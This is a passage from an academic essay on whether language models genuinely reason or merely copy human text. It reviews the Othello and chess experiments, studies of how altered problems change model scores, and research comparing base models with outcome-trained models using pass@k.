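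Human imitation differs from pretraining because it is selective and requires learners to turn what they see into movements of their own. People also do more than imitate. They have aims, see the things that words refer to, act and find out what happens, and keep learning. Anyone who thinks that imitation in itself disqualifies a model has to explain why it doesn't disqualify a student who learned deduction by copying proofs. The claim that imitation disqualifies a learner who has nothing else is easier to defend. That is an objection to base models, and it would apply equally if people had written none of the text.

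## What learning by copying alone produces

A base model is trained only by imitation, and so is a model that developers have trained further only on worked solutions or on another model's reasoning traces. Because nothing in this training rewards the learner for being right, these models show what copying alone produces and are the natural test of the limit reading.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

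It seems obvious that a system trained to match human text can at best match humans. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that this is a mistake about what training asks for. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. An entry might read "8,051 = 83 × 97". Its author picked two primes and multiplied them. A model reads from left to right, so it meets 8,051 first and has to predict 83, which it can do reliably only by factoring. (Predicting 97 is easier, because by then the model can divide.)

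The smaller factor of 8,051 must be below the square root of 8,051, about 89.7, and there are 24 primes below that. A model that knows the primes but can't tell which of them divides 8,051 might give each a probability of 1/24, for a loss of 3.18. A model that can factor gets a loss close to 0. Pretraining therefore rewards factoring, although nobody who wrote the page factored anything.

This counts against premise 1 of the objection from origins, the claim that a model produces steps of reasoning because similar steps occur in human text. The page contains the answers to factoring problems but not the steps for finding them. A model that learned to factor from it would have learned from human text without copying anyone's method.

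Yudkowsky adds cases where the writer had another advantage over the model. Scientists write up a result after the experiment, but a model has to predict it from the earlier part of the paper. An author may spend hours on a paragraph, while the model gets one pass through its layers for each word. Predicting mistakes also takes skill, and Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays an error-prone character and guesses which errors to make, without being error-prone herself.

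So far this describes only the training target. Yudkowsky concedes that GPT models won't factor products of sizeable primes, and the loss doesn't supply a method. Training changes the weights in small steps, so it finds a factoring method only if a series of small improvements leads to one. Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pressed this point. One accused Yudkowsky of drawing conclusions about the trained models from the claim that their training task is prediction. Another replied to his claim that the task is harder than being a human by pointing out that nobody plays perfect chess either, so most tasks are "harder" in that sense. The remaining claim is narrower, but it defeats the simplest argument for the limit reading. Pretraining keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level, so whether models get past that level is a question for experiments.

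### A board that nobody described

The Othello experiment is the best-known evidence that prediction can teach a procedure. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on 20 million Othello games, written only as lists of moves. A player must place a disc so that it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. Which moves are legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board, which keep changing.

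On Othello games it hadn't seen, the network's first choice of move was illegal in 0.01% of positions, against 93.29% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new network on the rest. The new network's error rate was 0.02%, so it can't have been reciting games.

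The researchers could use classifiers to recover the board from the network's internal activity, but this doesn't show that the network uses the information. They tested whether it does by altering the activity until their classifier gave a different colour for one square. If the network uses its board to choose moves, its predictions should then fit the altered board. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the alteration and 0.12 with it. The method also worked on boards that no legal game could reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

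Some suspected that the classifier, itself a small neural network, was working out the board rather than reading it from the original network's activity. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) answered this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They showed that a much simpler classifier, which only takes weighted sums of the activity, can read the board if discs are labelled "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the measurement on the original network and found that the simple classifier was right 74.5% of the time with black and white labels and 98.6% of the time with "mine" and "yours".

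Other results show that the network learned less than a human player would. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained networks further to write out the whole board. The networks often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the true one. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why. Some squares make no difference to the next move, so predicting that move does not require tracking them. The network learns them only because they matter to later moves and because it uses the same weights at every point in the game. Rofin and colleagues confirmed that the network represents these squares less well. The link between board and move may also be weaker in other networks. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*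 (2026) reports that the activity from which its classifiers read the board was almost independent of the activity that determined the next move.

Vafa and colleagues found a starker gap between prediction and understanding in physics. They trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits, and it predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it to give the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a grasp of the underlying law. But lacking the law doesn't rule out reasoning, since Kepler predicted orbits without the law of gravitation and was certainly reasoning.

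The Othello network is evidence that next-word training can produce more than a store of phrases. A program generated the training games by choosing random legal moves, so they contained no player's thinking to copy. The network learned a procedure for working out legal moves, though a narrow one shaped by the prediction task.

### Outplaying the players

Chess allows a direct test of the limit reading because players have ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the moves of human games from the website Lichess. One network learned only from games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. None received the rules, the ratings or any reward for winning. The first two played at around 1500, well above any of the players they had learned from, but the third played no better than its sources.

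The improvement depends on how the network picks a move, which developers control with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1 the network plays each move as often as its learned probabilities say, and near 0 it always plays the move it considers most likely. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise blunders, making no single blunder more than 10% of the time. A network that reproduces these shares also plays the best move 40% of the time. If it always plays the likeliest move, in effect taking a vote among the players, it plays the best one every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that, when every player faces the same positions, a perfect copy at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best player, because its performance is the average of the players' performances.

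The vote works only if people make different mistakes. If 60 pages in 100 gave 398 for 17 × 24, the low-temperature model would be wrong every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is roughly why the third network failed to improve, since stronger players vary less in their moves. In a follow-up experiment, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on texts by simulated experts writing about an invented world. Each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, but their errors were random. After training on 100 of these experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

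Zhang and colleagues claim only that the network removed its sources' errors, and they say they have no evidence of novel abstract reasoning. They may be slightly too modest. Most positions after about the sixteenth move occur only once in their data, so the network can't simply pick the most common move there. It must judge an unfamiliar position by its likeness to others.

The limit reading is therefore false if it means that a copier can't outperform the people it copied. A better version is that a copier can't handle kinds of situation its sources never met, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that chess models correctly applied rules they knew to boards unlike any in their training. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which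 chess models learned from games where nobody ever gave check. Models that had trained on replies to check scored between 0.85 and 0.91 for legal replies. Without that training, the smallest model, with 9.7 million weights, scored 0.45 and the largest, with 163 million, scored 0.52, so making the network bigger closed only a little of the gap.

### What the model draws on

Ordinary language models train on too much text for anyone to look through it for the answer to each question. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) instead estimated how much each document had contributed to an answer. Their method approximates how the probability of the answer would change if one document had counted for slightly more in training. They applied it to two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, using 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining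 text.

"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" compares factual questions with simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line. For each factual question, the model relied on a different set of training documents, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. For the mathematical questions, a document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others that used different numbers. The influential documents usually contained neither the answers nor the results of intermediate steps, but many of them demonstrated the method in a formula or a piece of code.

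This fits the student who learns from a textbook better than the student with the answer sheet. It supports premise 1, since the method came from people, but it weakens the suspicion that the model is recalling answers. The evidence is limited because 2.5 billion tokens are a small part of such models' training data, and the rest may have contained the answers. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments that controlled the training data instead. Pretraining on the output of simple algorithms improved particular reasoning skills.

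### Where the text shows through

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) showed that language models apply a procedure less accurately when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text. A model that had cleanly learned the procedure would apply it equally well whatever the answer was. In one task, models had to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, though the rule was the same.

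In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same group repeated the tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained specifically to reason. o1 did much better than the earlier models, especially on unusual variants of familiar tasks, but its accuracy still depended on how likely the correct answer was. On the decoding task, it ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, and o1 wrote longer reasoning traces for the unlikely ones.

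The simplest explanation is that the models combine an unreliable procedure with strong expectations about text. Suppose the letters favour an odd word over a common one by 3 to 1, but the common word is ten times as frequent. The model will then favour the common word by 10 to 3. People do the same when they read bad handwriting. The effect is evidence that the models depend on text, but a system with no decoding procedure would hardly ever get unlikely messages right, and GPT-4 got 13% of them right.

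Models also tend to do worse when school problems are altered. Mirzadeh and colleagues, in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), turned 100 arithmetic word problems from a standard test into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Scores varied from version to version, and on average they fell when the numbers changed. Some of the variation is chance, since a model that gets 80% of such questions right will vary by about 4 points from one set of 100 to the next. Chance is a less likely explanation for the fall in the average, but that could come from recall of the published problems or from harder sums in the new versions. The researchers also added remarks that sounded relevant but weren't, for example that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were smaller than average. Scores dropped by up to 65%, often because models used these remarks in the calculation, for example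 by subtracting the five kiwis.

Those results are now old, and several of the models were small. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave newer models a harder test, using competition problems. Each problem was changed slightly in two ways, one that left the original method of solution intact and one that made it fail. The second kind of change was the one that lowered scores, by about 16 points for o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1. The researchers noticed that models often applied the familiar method without checking whether it still worked.

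This is the plaster cast's failing, and children do the same with the puzzle box. In both the children and the models, it shows that the learner copied more than it should have, but not that it can only copy. These newer models had also had outcome training, so their remaining errors don't measure what copying alone can do, though they do suggest that later training doesn't remove the habits of pretraining all at once.

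### Copying the look of reasoning

Training a model on another model's reasoning traces is a clear case of learning by copying. In the 2025 paper *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a model with 32 billion weights on 17,000 long traces. Its score on the AIME, a math competition for American high-school students, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. The researchers then altered the traces to test which parts mattered. Training only on traces that ended in wrong answers gave an accuracy just 3.2% lower than training on correct ones. Shuffling or deleting steps reduced accuracy far more.

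In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on route-finding problems, each with a trace of the search for a solution. For some networks, they paired each problem with an unrelated trace. These networks found routes about as well as those trained on correct traces, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

Learning to look as if they were reasoning doesn't explain the models' higher scores, because a model can't copy a right answer from a trace that contains only a wrong one. The claim that they learned only this is partly right about the written steps, since false content did so little harm.

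The two experiments probably need different explanations. The Berkeley model had already seen a lot of mathematics, and the traces may have taught it methods for using that knowledge, such as trying a route, checking it and going back. That would explain why the order of steps mattered more than their truth. Base models can also reason better when given a suitable cue, without further training. Stechly's networks had no earlier knowledge to draw on. The traces may have helped them mainly by giving them room for extra computation, like the meaningless filler in the experiments by Pfau and colleagues.

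### Højer's case against genuine reasoning

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues from such findings that language models do not genuinely reason. He collects definitions of reasoning from the literature, which mostly describe thinking about something logically and systematically. He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next word given the current context, with no other memory. Training fits this rule to the regularities of a body of text. Nothing in the rule enforces logic, so any logic in the output comes from the data. He proposes calling what models do "inference", in the statistical sense of predicting from a sample.

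He also says what logical behaviour would require. A model should respond in nearly the same way to two contexts that differ only in ways that logic ignores:

distance(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

Here κ(· | x) is the model's distribution over next words in context x, and t is a change that preserves the logic, such as a new name in a word problem. The quantity ε measures how far the model is from ideal, and δ measures how often it fails to draw a conclusion that a rule of logic allows. Højer points out that real models have ε and δ above 0.

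The Markov description doesn't show that a model can't reason, because it fits almost anything. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a context of 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible contexts, and a kernel can assign any next-word probabilities to each. One such kernel gives probability 1 to the right product after every multiplication. A pocket calculator also fits the description. So does a model after outcome training, so if the description ruled out reasoning, it would do so however the model was trained, and the objection would be to the model's mechanism rather than its origins.

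The part of Højer's argument that concerns origins is the step from "training doesn't enforce logic" to "the model has no logic beyond the data's regularities". The Othello network is a counterexample to the general form of that step. Nothing in its training required it to represent the board, but it developed a representation because that was useful for prediction. Whether a model has learned a rule or a set of surface patterns varies between models, so each one has to be examined.

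Højer's measure ε is a good test, but he proposes it without running it. Vafa and colleagues ran something close to it on Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that had fully learned the game should treat them alike. They trained networks on small new tasks that gave each board an arbitrary label, then checked how often two sequences with the same board received the same answer. A network of the type that language models use scored 0.70 after learning Othello and 0.71 without learning it, where 1 is perfect. On this test, the network's knowledge of the board didn't carry over to new uses, as Højer suspected.

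The problem is how Højer interprets a score above 0. He cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for the principle that a rational decision-maker's choices should not depend on how the options are described. Their best-known experiments showed that people routinely break this principle, for example by choosing differently when the same medical outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths. If any violation rules out reasoning, then people don't reason. If reasoning allows some violations, Højer needs a threshold and measurements of both people and models, and he gives neither. His definition also requires that reasoning be a kind of thinking. A critic who denies that machines can think will say this settles the matter, but then the tests on altered problems were never relevant.

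## Base models compared with their outcome-trained versions

Base models, which are trained only to imitate human text, can solve some problems they have never seen, though not reliably. When developers add outcome training, scores on mathematics and programming tests go up, sometimes steeply. The model may have learned to reason in ways it couldn't before. On the elicitation view, the model already had the ability from pretraining, and outcome training only makes it use that ability more often.

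The elicitation view would help a defender of the objection from origins. According to Premise 1, a model produces steps of reasoning because people wrote similar steps. Outcome training looks like a counterexample, since it rewards right answers regardless of what people wrote. But if outcome training only brings out what the model had already learned by predicting text, the defender can answer that the source of the reasoning hasn't changed.

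### One attempt or many

Researchers test the elicitation view by giving the base model more attempts. They score it with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has the same probability p of solving a problem each time it tries, then

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts and a 99% chance in 256. So pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k for a large k comes closer to measuring what it can do at all.

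Suppose a test has 100 problems. The base model has a 2% chance of solving each one, while the trained version has a 60% chance on 70 of them and no chance on the other 30. With one attempt at each problem, the trained version scores 42% on average and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts, the base model solves about 99% of the problems at least once and the trained version 70%. On the elicitation view, base models should catch up in this way as the number of attempts grows. If outcome training had taught the model to solve new kinds of problem, the trained version should stay ahead.

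Researchers usually don't run a separate experiment for each value of k. They collect n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of k attempts would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If 2 of 16 attempts are right, pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 45%.

When k is large, pass@k can count lucky guesses as successes. Answers in the AIME, an American school math competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 0.1% chance of being right. The chance of at least one correct guess is 23% in 256 attempts and 64% in 1,024. Guessing a program that passes a set of tests is much harder, so pass@k is more trustworthy for code.

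Failing at large k also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. If training lowers the chance of solving a problem from 2% to 0.1% per attempt, pass@256 falls from 99% to 23%, but the model can still solve it. No value of k marks the limit of a model's ability, because even a program that typed random words would eventually write out any proof.

### The base model catches up

The best-known comparison is by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They took base models from two families, Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and versions that other researchers had outcome-trained on mathematics problems. They tested both versions of each model on six sets of mathematics problems, using the same prompts with no worked examples.

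The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each (k = 1). The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set of problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more than its trained version at k = 128. Even trained models chosen for their strong AIME results eventually lost their lead, including one that started nearly 30 points ahead. The pattern was similar for programming problems and for mathematics problems with diagrams.

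Yue and colleagues also ran their own outcome training on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, using 2,000 competition problems. They tested it at intervals on those problems and on 821 similar ones it hadn't trained on.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
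| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model far more reliable but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts. In another comparison, Yue and colleagues found that training increased both the number of problems the model nearly always solved and the number it never solved.

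The trained models mostly succeeded on problems the base models could already solve. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a batch of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model also solved 19 of those.

The researchers allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each AIME problem, so there was a serious risk that a model would reach some correct answers by luck. They first asked the base model to answer the 2024 problems directly, without any working, and removed those it occasionally got right. On the 18 of 30 problems that remained, the trained and base models' curves still crossed. They then read the reasoning traces behind correct answers to the hardest remaining problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved seven of these. One case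 was unclear, and five of the other six had at least one trace with valid reasoning. The trained model had solved six, four of which had a valid trace. On an easier test of school arithmetic, the researchers found a valid trace for 24 of the 25 hardest problems the base model solved and 23 of the 25 hardest the trained model solved.

So the base models did more than guess. The AIME samples are tiny, though, and the check requires only one valid trace per problem. A few of the pass@k successes on the hardest problems were evidently luck.

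Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper bound on what current outcome training achieves, but their data fit this less neatly than they suggest. When they repeated the training with six different algorithms, all six trained models beat the base model's 96.2% at pass@256 on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 competition problems. The margins were only 0.2 to 1.2 points, or one to six problems, and with scores this close to 100% the test is weak evidence either way. Three of the six trained models also matched or narrowly beat the base model at pass@256 on other problems they hadn't trained on. It is safer to conclude that the trained models' lead mostly disappears with that many samples.

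They also argue that the base model was already likely to write the trained model's solutions. They measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the pretraining loss averaged over a text's words, which is lower for more predictable text. The trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the more predictable of its own. The test used 16 solutions by each model to just two problems, and averaging can hide a few unlikely but crucial words. Suppose a solution is 1,000 words long and the base model would write five crucial words with a probability of only 0.001 each. Those five words raise the perplexity by about 3.5%, yet the base model would write all five only once in 10¹⁵ attempts. It might reach the same idea in other words, but perplexity doesn't measure how likely that is.

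They attribute the ceiling to the way outcome training explores. A program that learns Go from scratch can start from random moves and keep improving. Random words almost never form a solution, so a language model has to start from pretraining, and its attempts stay close to what it would have written before outcome training. Attempts that depart further usually turn into nonsense and get no reward.

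Yue and colleagues tested a model trained on the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger system, and it beat its base model at every value of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. This result fits poorly with the expectation that outcome training frees models from imitation, because here imitation extended what the model could do. However, DeepSeek-R1 had itself been through large-scale outcome training, so the skill copied by the model trained on its traces may have come partly from that training.

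### How little it takes to bring reasoning out

If the ability is already in the base model, a small intervention might elicit it without further training. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of a model's answer and let it write the rest. They needed no answer key to choose these openings. From the model's own common openings, they picked the one that led to the most agreement among its answers to a problem.

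For Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, the best opening was a full stop and two line breaks, followed by "Okay". It raised the base model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above the outcome-trained version's 75%. For Qwen3-14B, opening with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%. Outcome training made these openings much more common, raising the probability of Olmo's from 0.14 to 0.65. The base and outcome-trained models differed most in their first two tokens. After a shared opening, their predictions of what came next were mostly the same.

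The "Okay" opening also made Olmo's answers longer, so the extra room for computation might explain its higher scores. Wang and colleagues compared it with other openings, some of which produced answers twice as long but scored worse than no fixed opening. The "Okay" opening also scored best when they cut every answer to the same length. It seems to start the model on the kind of text in which a writer works through a problem carefully.

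Researchers who look inside a network find something similar in smaller models. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) broke a network's internal activity down into components called features, many of which respond to something a person can recognise, and followed the same features through outcome training. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, training most strengthened the features that respond to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the marks that surround a formula. It weakened features for the people and units in a problem.

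Much of the gain on that model came from putting answers in the right format. Du and colleagues scored every answer by a strict measure, which counted it only if it was correct and inside the required tags, and by a lenient one, which counted any correct answer. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% by the strict measure and from 27.5% to 30.8% by the lenient one, and the second increase is within the margin of error. When they added the strengthened features to the untrained model's activity, that model did about as well as the trained one by both measures.

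They then asked whether training had enabled the model to solve problems that the base model could not. For a related model designed for mathematics, they found 29 school arithmetic problems that the base model got wrong when it always wrote its most likely next word, and that the trained version got right. When the base model tried each problem 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once. It was right on 23.5% of single attempts and had a 78% chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts (pass@8). The result supports the elicitation view for problems like these, which the base model often solved anyway, but doesn't test it on difficult ones.

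Du and colleagues also found a set of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model cut its accuracy on one test from 35.8% to 24.2%, but artificially switching them on in the base model recovered little of the benefit of training. The features stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but faded in the base model. So the features existed before training, and training may have made the model use them for longer. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how "ability" is defined.

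### Where a cue isn't enough

A good opening recovers much less on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one that ran the chess experiments) tested Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights, on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. Outcome training raised the model's accuracy on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%.

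They built a hybrid of the two models to find where this gain came from. Both models read the same text, and the hybrid used the trained model's choice whenever their most probable next tokens differed. Otherwise, the base model wrote the next token. The hybrid took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model and recovered 90.5% of the gain. The 95% confidence interval was 77% to 109%, so the data are compatible with a full recovery.

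| What wrote the answer | pass@1 on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, using its own favourite token where the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| Hybrid that borrows the trained model's token there | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" at set points | 4.5% |

Starting the answer with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain, and most of the rest came from choices later in the answer. Using the base model's own favourite token at the same points helped much less, so those choices weren't just a stronger form of the base model's preferences. Zhang and colleagues also tried a sampling method that favours solutions to which the base model already assigns high probability. It raised accuracy on the easier MATH-500 problems from 71.1% to 73.5%, against 84.4% for the trained model, but gave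 no consistent gain on the AIME.

These results rule out the simplest version of the elicitation view, which holds that training only makes the base model's most likely solutions more likely. They also count against the idea that the model only learned to sound thoughtful. The trained model writes "Wait" more often, but making the base model write it by rule cut its accuracy by more than half. Zhang and colleagues also examined successful hybrid answers to problems the base model had always failed. About three-quarters of the borrowed tokens in those answers were ordinary words, and only a few per cent were openings and pauses.

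The hybrid's answers average about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 tokens per answer, which is more than the phrase "a few decisions" in the paper's title suggests. If a strong chess player overruled a weak one on one move in 25, we wouldn't say the weak player had won the game alone. The hybrid also needs the trained model at every step to find where the two models disagree. The experiment shows that outcome training changed the model's choices at relatively few points, but it doesn't show how much skill those choices took.

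The trained model lost its lead at large k, as Yue and colleagues would predict. At pass@256, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. The hybrid solved 67.5%, clearly more than the trained model, but its margin over the base model could have been due to chance. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training created solutions the base model couldn't have found. Their result shows that a trained model's own score at large k can understate what it learned, because training also made its answers less varied. In 16 attempts at a problem, the base model averaged 15.6 different openings and the trained model 3.2.

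### Training for longer, or with help

Yue and colleagues tested particular training runs and left open whether much longer training could let a model solve problems its base model can't. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand the range of problems a model can solve. One well-established case would show that the base model doesn't set a permanent limit, even if many shorter runs never exceed it. But training length can't be the whole explanation, because in Yue and colleagues' own run, continuing from 150 to 450 steps made the model more reliable while reducing its pass@256.

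Du and colleagues found some support for longer training. Their small model seemed to stop improving, but only because the training schedule kept shrinking each adjustment to the weights. When they trained it for another 2,000 steps with adjustments of constant size, accuracy by the lenient measure rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They call this a genuine gain in reasoning, since better formatting can't explain it. But they measured accuracy on a single attempt and don't report whether the base model would have solved the same problems with more attempts, so the elicitation view could still explain the gain.

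Another approach gives the model help where outcome training has nothing to work with. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, start from how a common training method scores each attempt:

score = (reward − average reward for the problem) / (standard deviation + a tiny constant)

If one of eight attempts succeeds, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. The successful attempt scores about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so training favours whatever the successful attempt did. If all eight fail, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt will fail all eight 85% of the time, so models seldom learn anything from outcome training on problems at the edge of their ability.

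Cai and colleagues used 256 attempts per problem to find that edge. They trained the model to copy a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near it, then applied outcome training, and repeated the cycle three times. Across three tests and five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models. Ordinary outcome training lowered it by 0.5 points.

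This is evidence that a model can end up solving problems its starting version almost never solves, but not that outcome training alone can achieve this, because the teacher's solutions came first. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report 20.3% on MATH-500 for Qwen3-8B on a single attempt, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for the base version of that model. Something in the set-up may have lowered the starting scores, in which case part of the improvement could again come from prompts or formatting. In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) likewise warn that the training algorithm, the choice of data and the way researchers sample answers all affect the score, which makes it hard to credit a gain to the reward.

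### Short problems and long ones

The largest model in any of these comparisons has 32 billion weights, and the researchers' own training runs mostly lasted a few hundred steps. The models also answered without running programs or getting feedback before they finished. Leading companies train far larger systems, probably for much longer, and often on tasks that involve many actions. A larger base model gets a wider range of problems right at least occasionally, so it has more successes to learn from. It may also have more hidden ability for training to bring out. The small studies don't settle which of these effects matters more.

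The length of a problem also matters. Suppose a solution takes five steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time, so it gets the whole solution right 33% of the time. If outcome training raises each step to 99%, the trained model will succeed 95% of the time, but the base model will catch up within a handful of attempts. If the solution takes 50 steps, the base model's chance is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000, and the trained model's is 61%. Even with 256 attempts, the base model will find the solution only 0.4% of the time.

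The training made the same change in both cases, but it looks like elicitation on the short problem and a new ability on the long one. The gap will usually be smaller than in this example, because real steps aren't independent and a model can recover from some of the mistakes it detects. But the example shows why catching up on school and competition problems is weak evidence that a base model could catch up on work that takes hundreds of steps.

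Practice on easier problems can also help a model solve harder ones. A model with a 0.01% chance of solving some problem would need 10,000 attempts on average to succeed once, so training on that problem directly would be nearly hopeless. If practice on other problems raised the chance to 2%, about one in seven batches of eight attempts would include a success, and outcome training on that problem could then work. A run that stops after a few hundred steps may end before this happens, though more steps might not be enough either. The training run whose pass@256 kept falling suggests that training can also narrow what a model tries.

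### Already there, but not copied

Even if the elicitation view is entirely right about a particular model, and the base model could already do what its outcome-trained version does, it doesn't follow that the model copied the ability from people, as the objection from origins requires. Pretraining can produce abilities that the people who wrote the training text didn't demonstrate. For example, the network trained on lists of Othello moves came to represent the board, which nobody had described to it. A base model that finds the answer to a new competition problem in 2% of its attempts succeeds at 20 times the rate of blind guessing. If a trace that reaches the answer is also valid, something in the model worked the answer out, and Yue and colleagues found at least one valid trace for most of the hard problems they checked.

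The selected material used late in Olmo-3-7B's pretraining also included reasoning traces written by machines rather than people, and 83% of these traces began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues showed that such text can turn a word into a cue. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of the material and repeated the late stage of training. When both models had to open their answers with "Chicken", the one trained on the altered text solved 37.2% of the MATH-500 problems, and one trained on the original text solved 2.4%. So part of what researchers find "already in the base model" may come from other models. If those models had been through outcome training, researchers who compared the base model with its own outcome-trained version would attribute the effects of that earlier training to pretraining.

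Being able to produce a solution is also different from producing it reliably. Imagine a student who finds the right proof once in 50 attempts and can't tell which attempt it was. She practises with the answers at the back of the book until she finds it 30 times in 50. Most teachers would say that she had learned something, even if every step of the proof had turned up in her earlier attempts. She got better at choosing steps because she practised with the answers. Outcome training can change a model's choices in the same way. This matters on Dretske's theory because he asks why an internal state came to cause an output, as well as whether the state was there before.

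In these small models, most of the steps do seem to come from pretraining, and so largely, though not only, from human text. This gives the objection some support. Outcome training changes which steps the model uses and how reliably it uses them. Showing that the steps are more than copies therefore requires examining what pretraining produced as well as what outcome training added.

Comparisons like these can't do much more to answer that question, because nobody can search trillions of words of training text for every step a model writes. When a base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, it may have partly remembered the solution or worked it out, and pass@k counts both as successes. To tell them apart, researchers need to know everything the model has seen, as they do when they train one from scratch on an invented grammar for rewriting strings of symbols.

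## Training experiments in which everything the model has seen is known

If a program generated all of a model's training text from known rules, researchers can be sure that a strategy was missing from it. When the program can write only certain kinds of step, a model trained only on its output has never seen any others. Another program can check every step the model writes as well as its final answer.

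### A grammar for rewriting letters

In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network from scratch in this way. Their invented grammar has 20 letters, and its rules let you replace each letter with one of up to three longer strings. In one version, a can become qs, q can become nd, and s can become iq. No two letters share a replacement string, so the rules also work backwards, and you can always replace nd with q.

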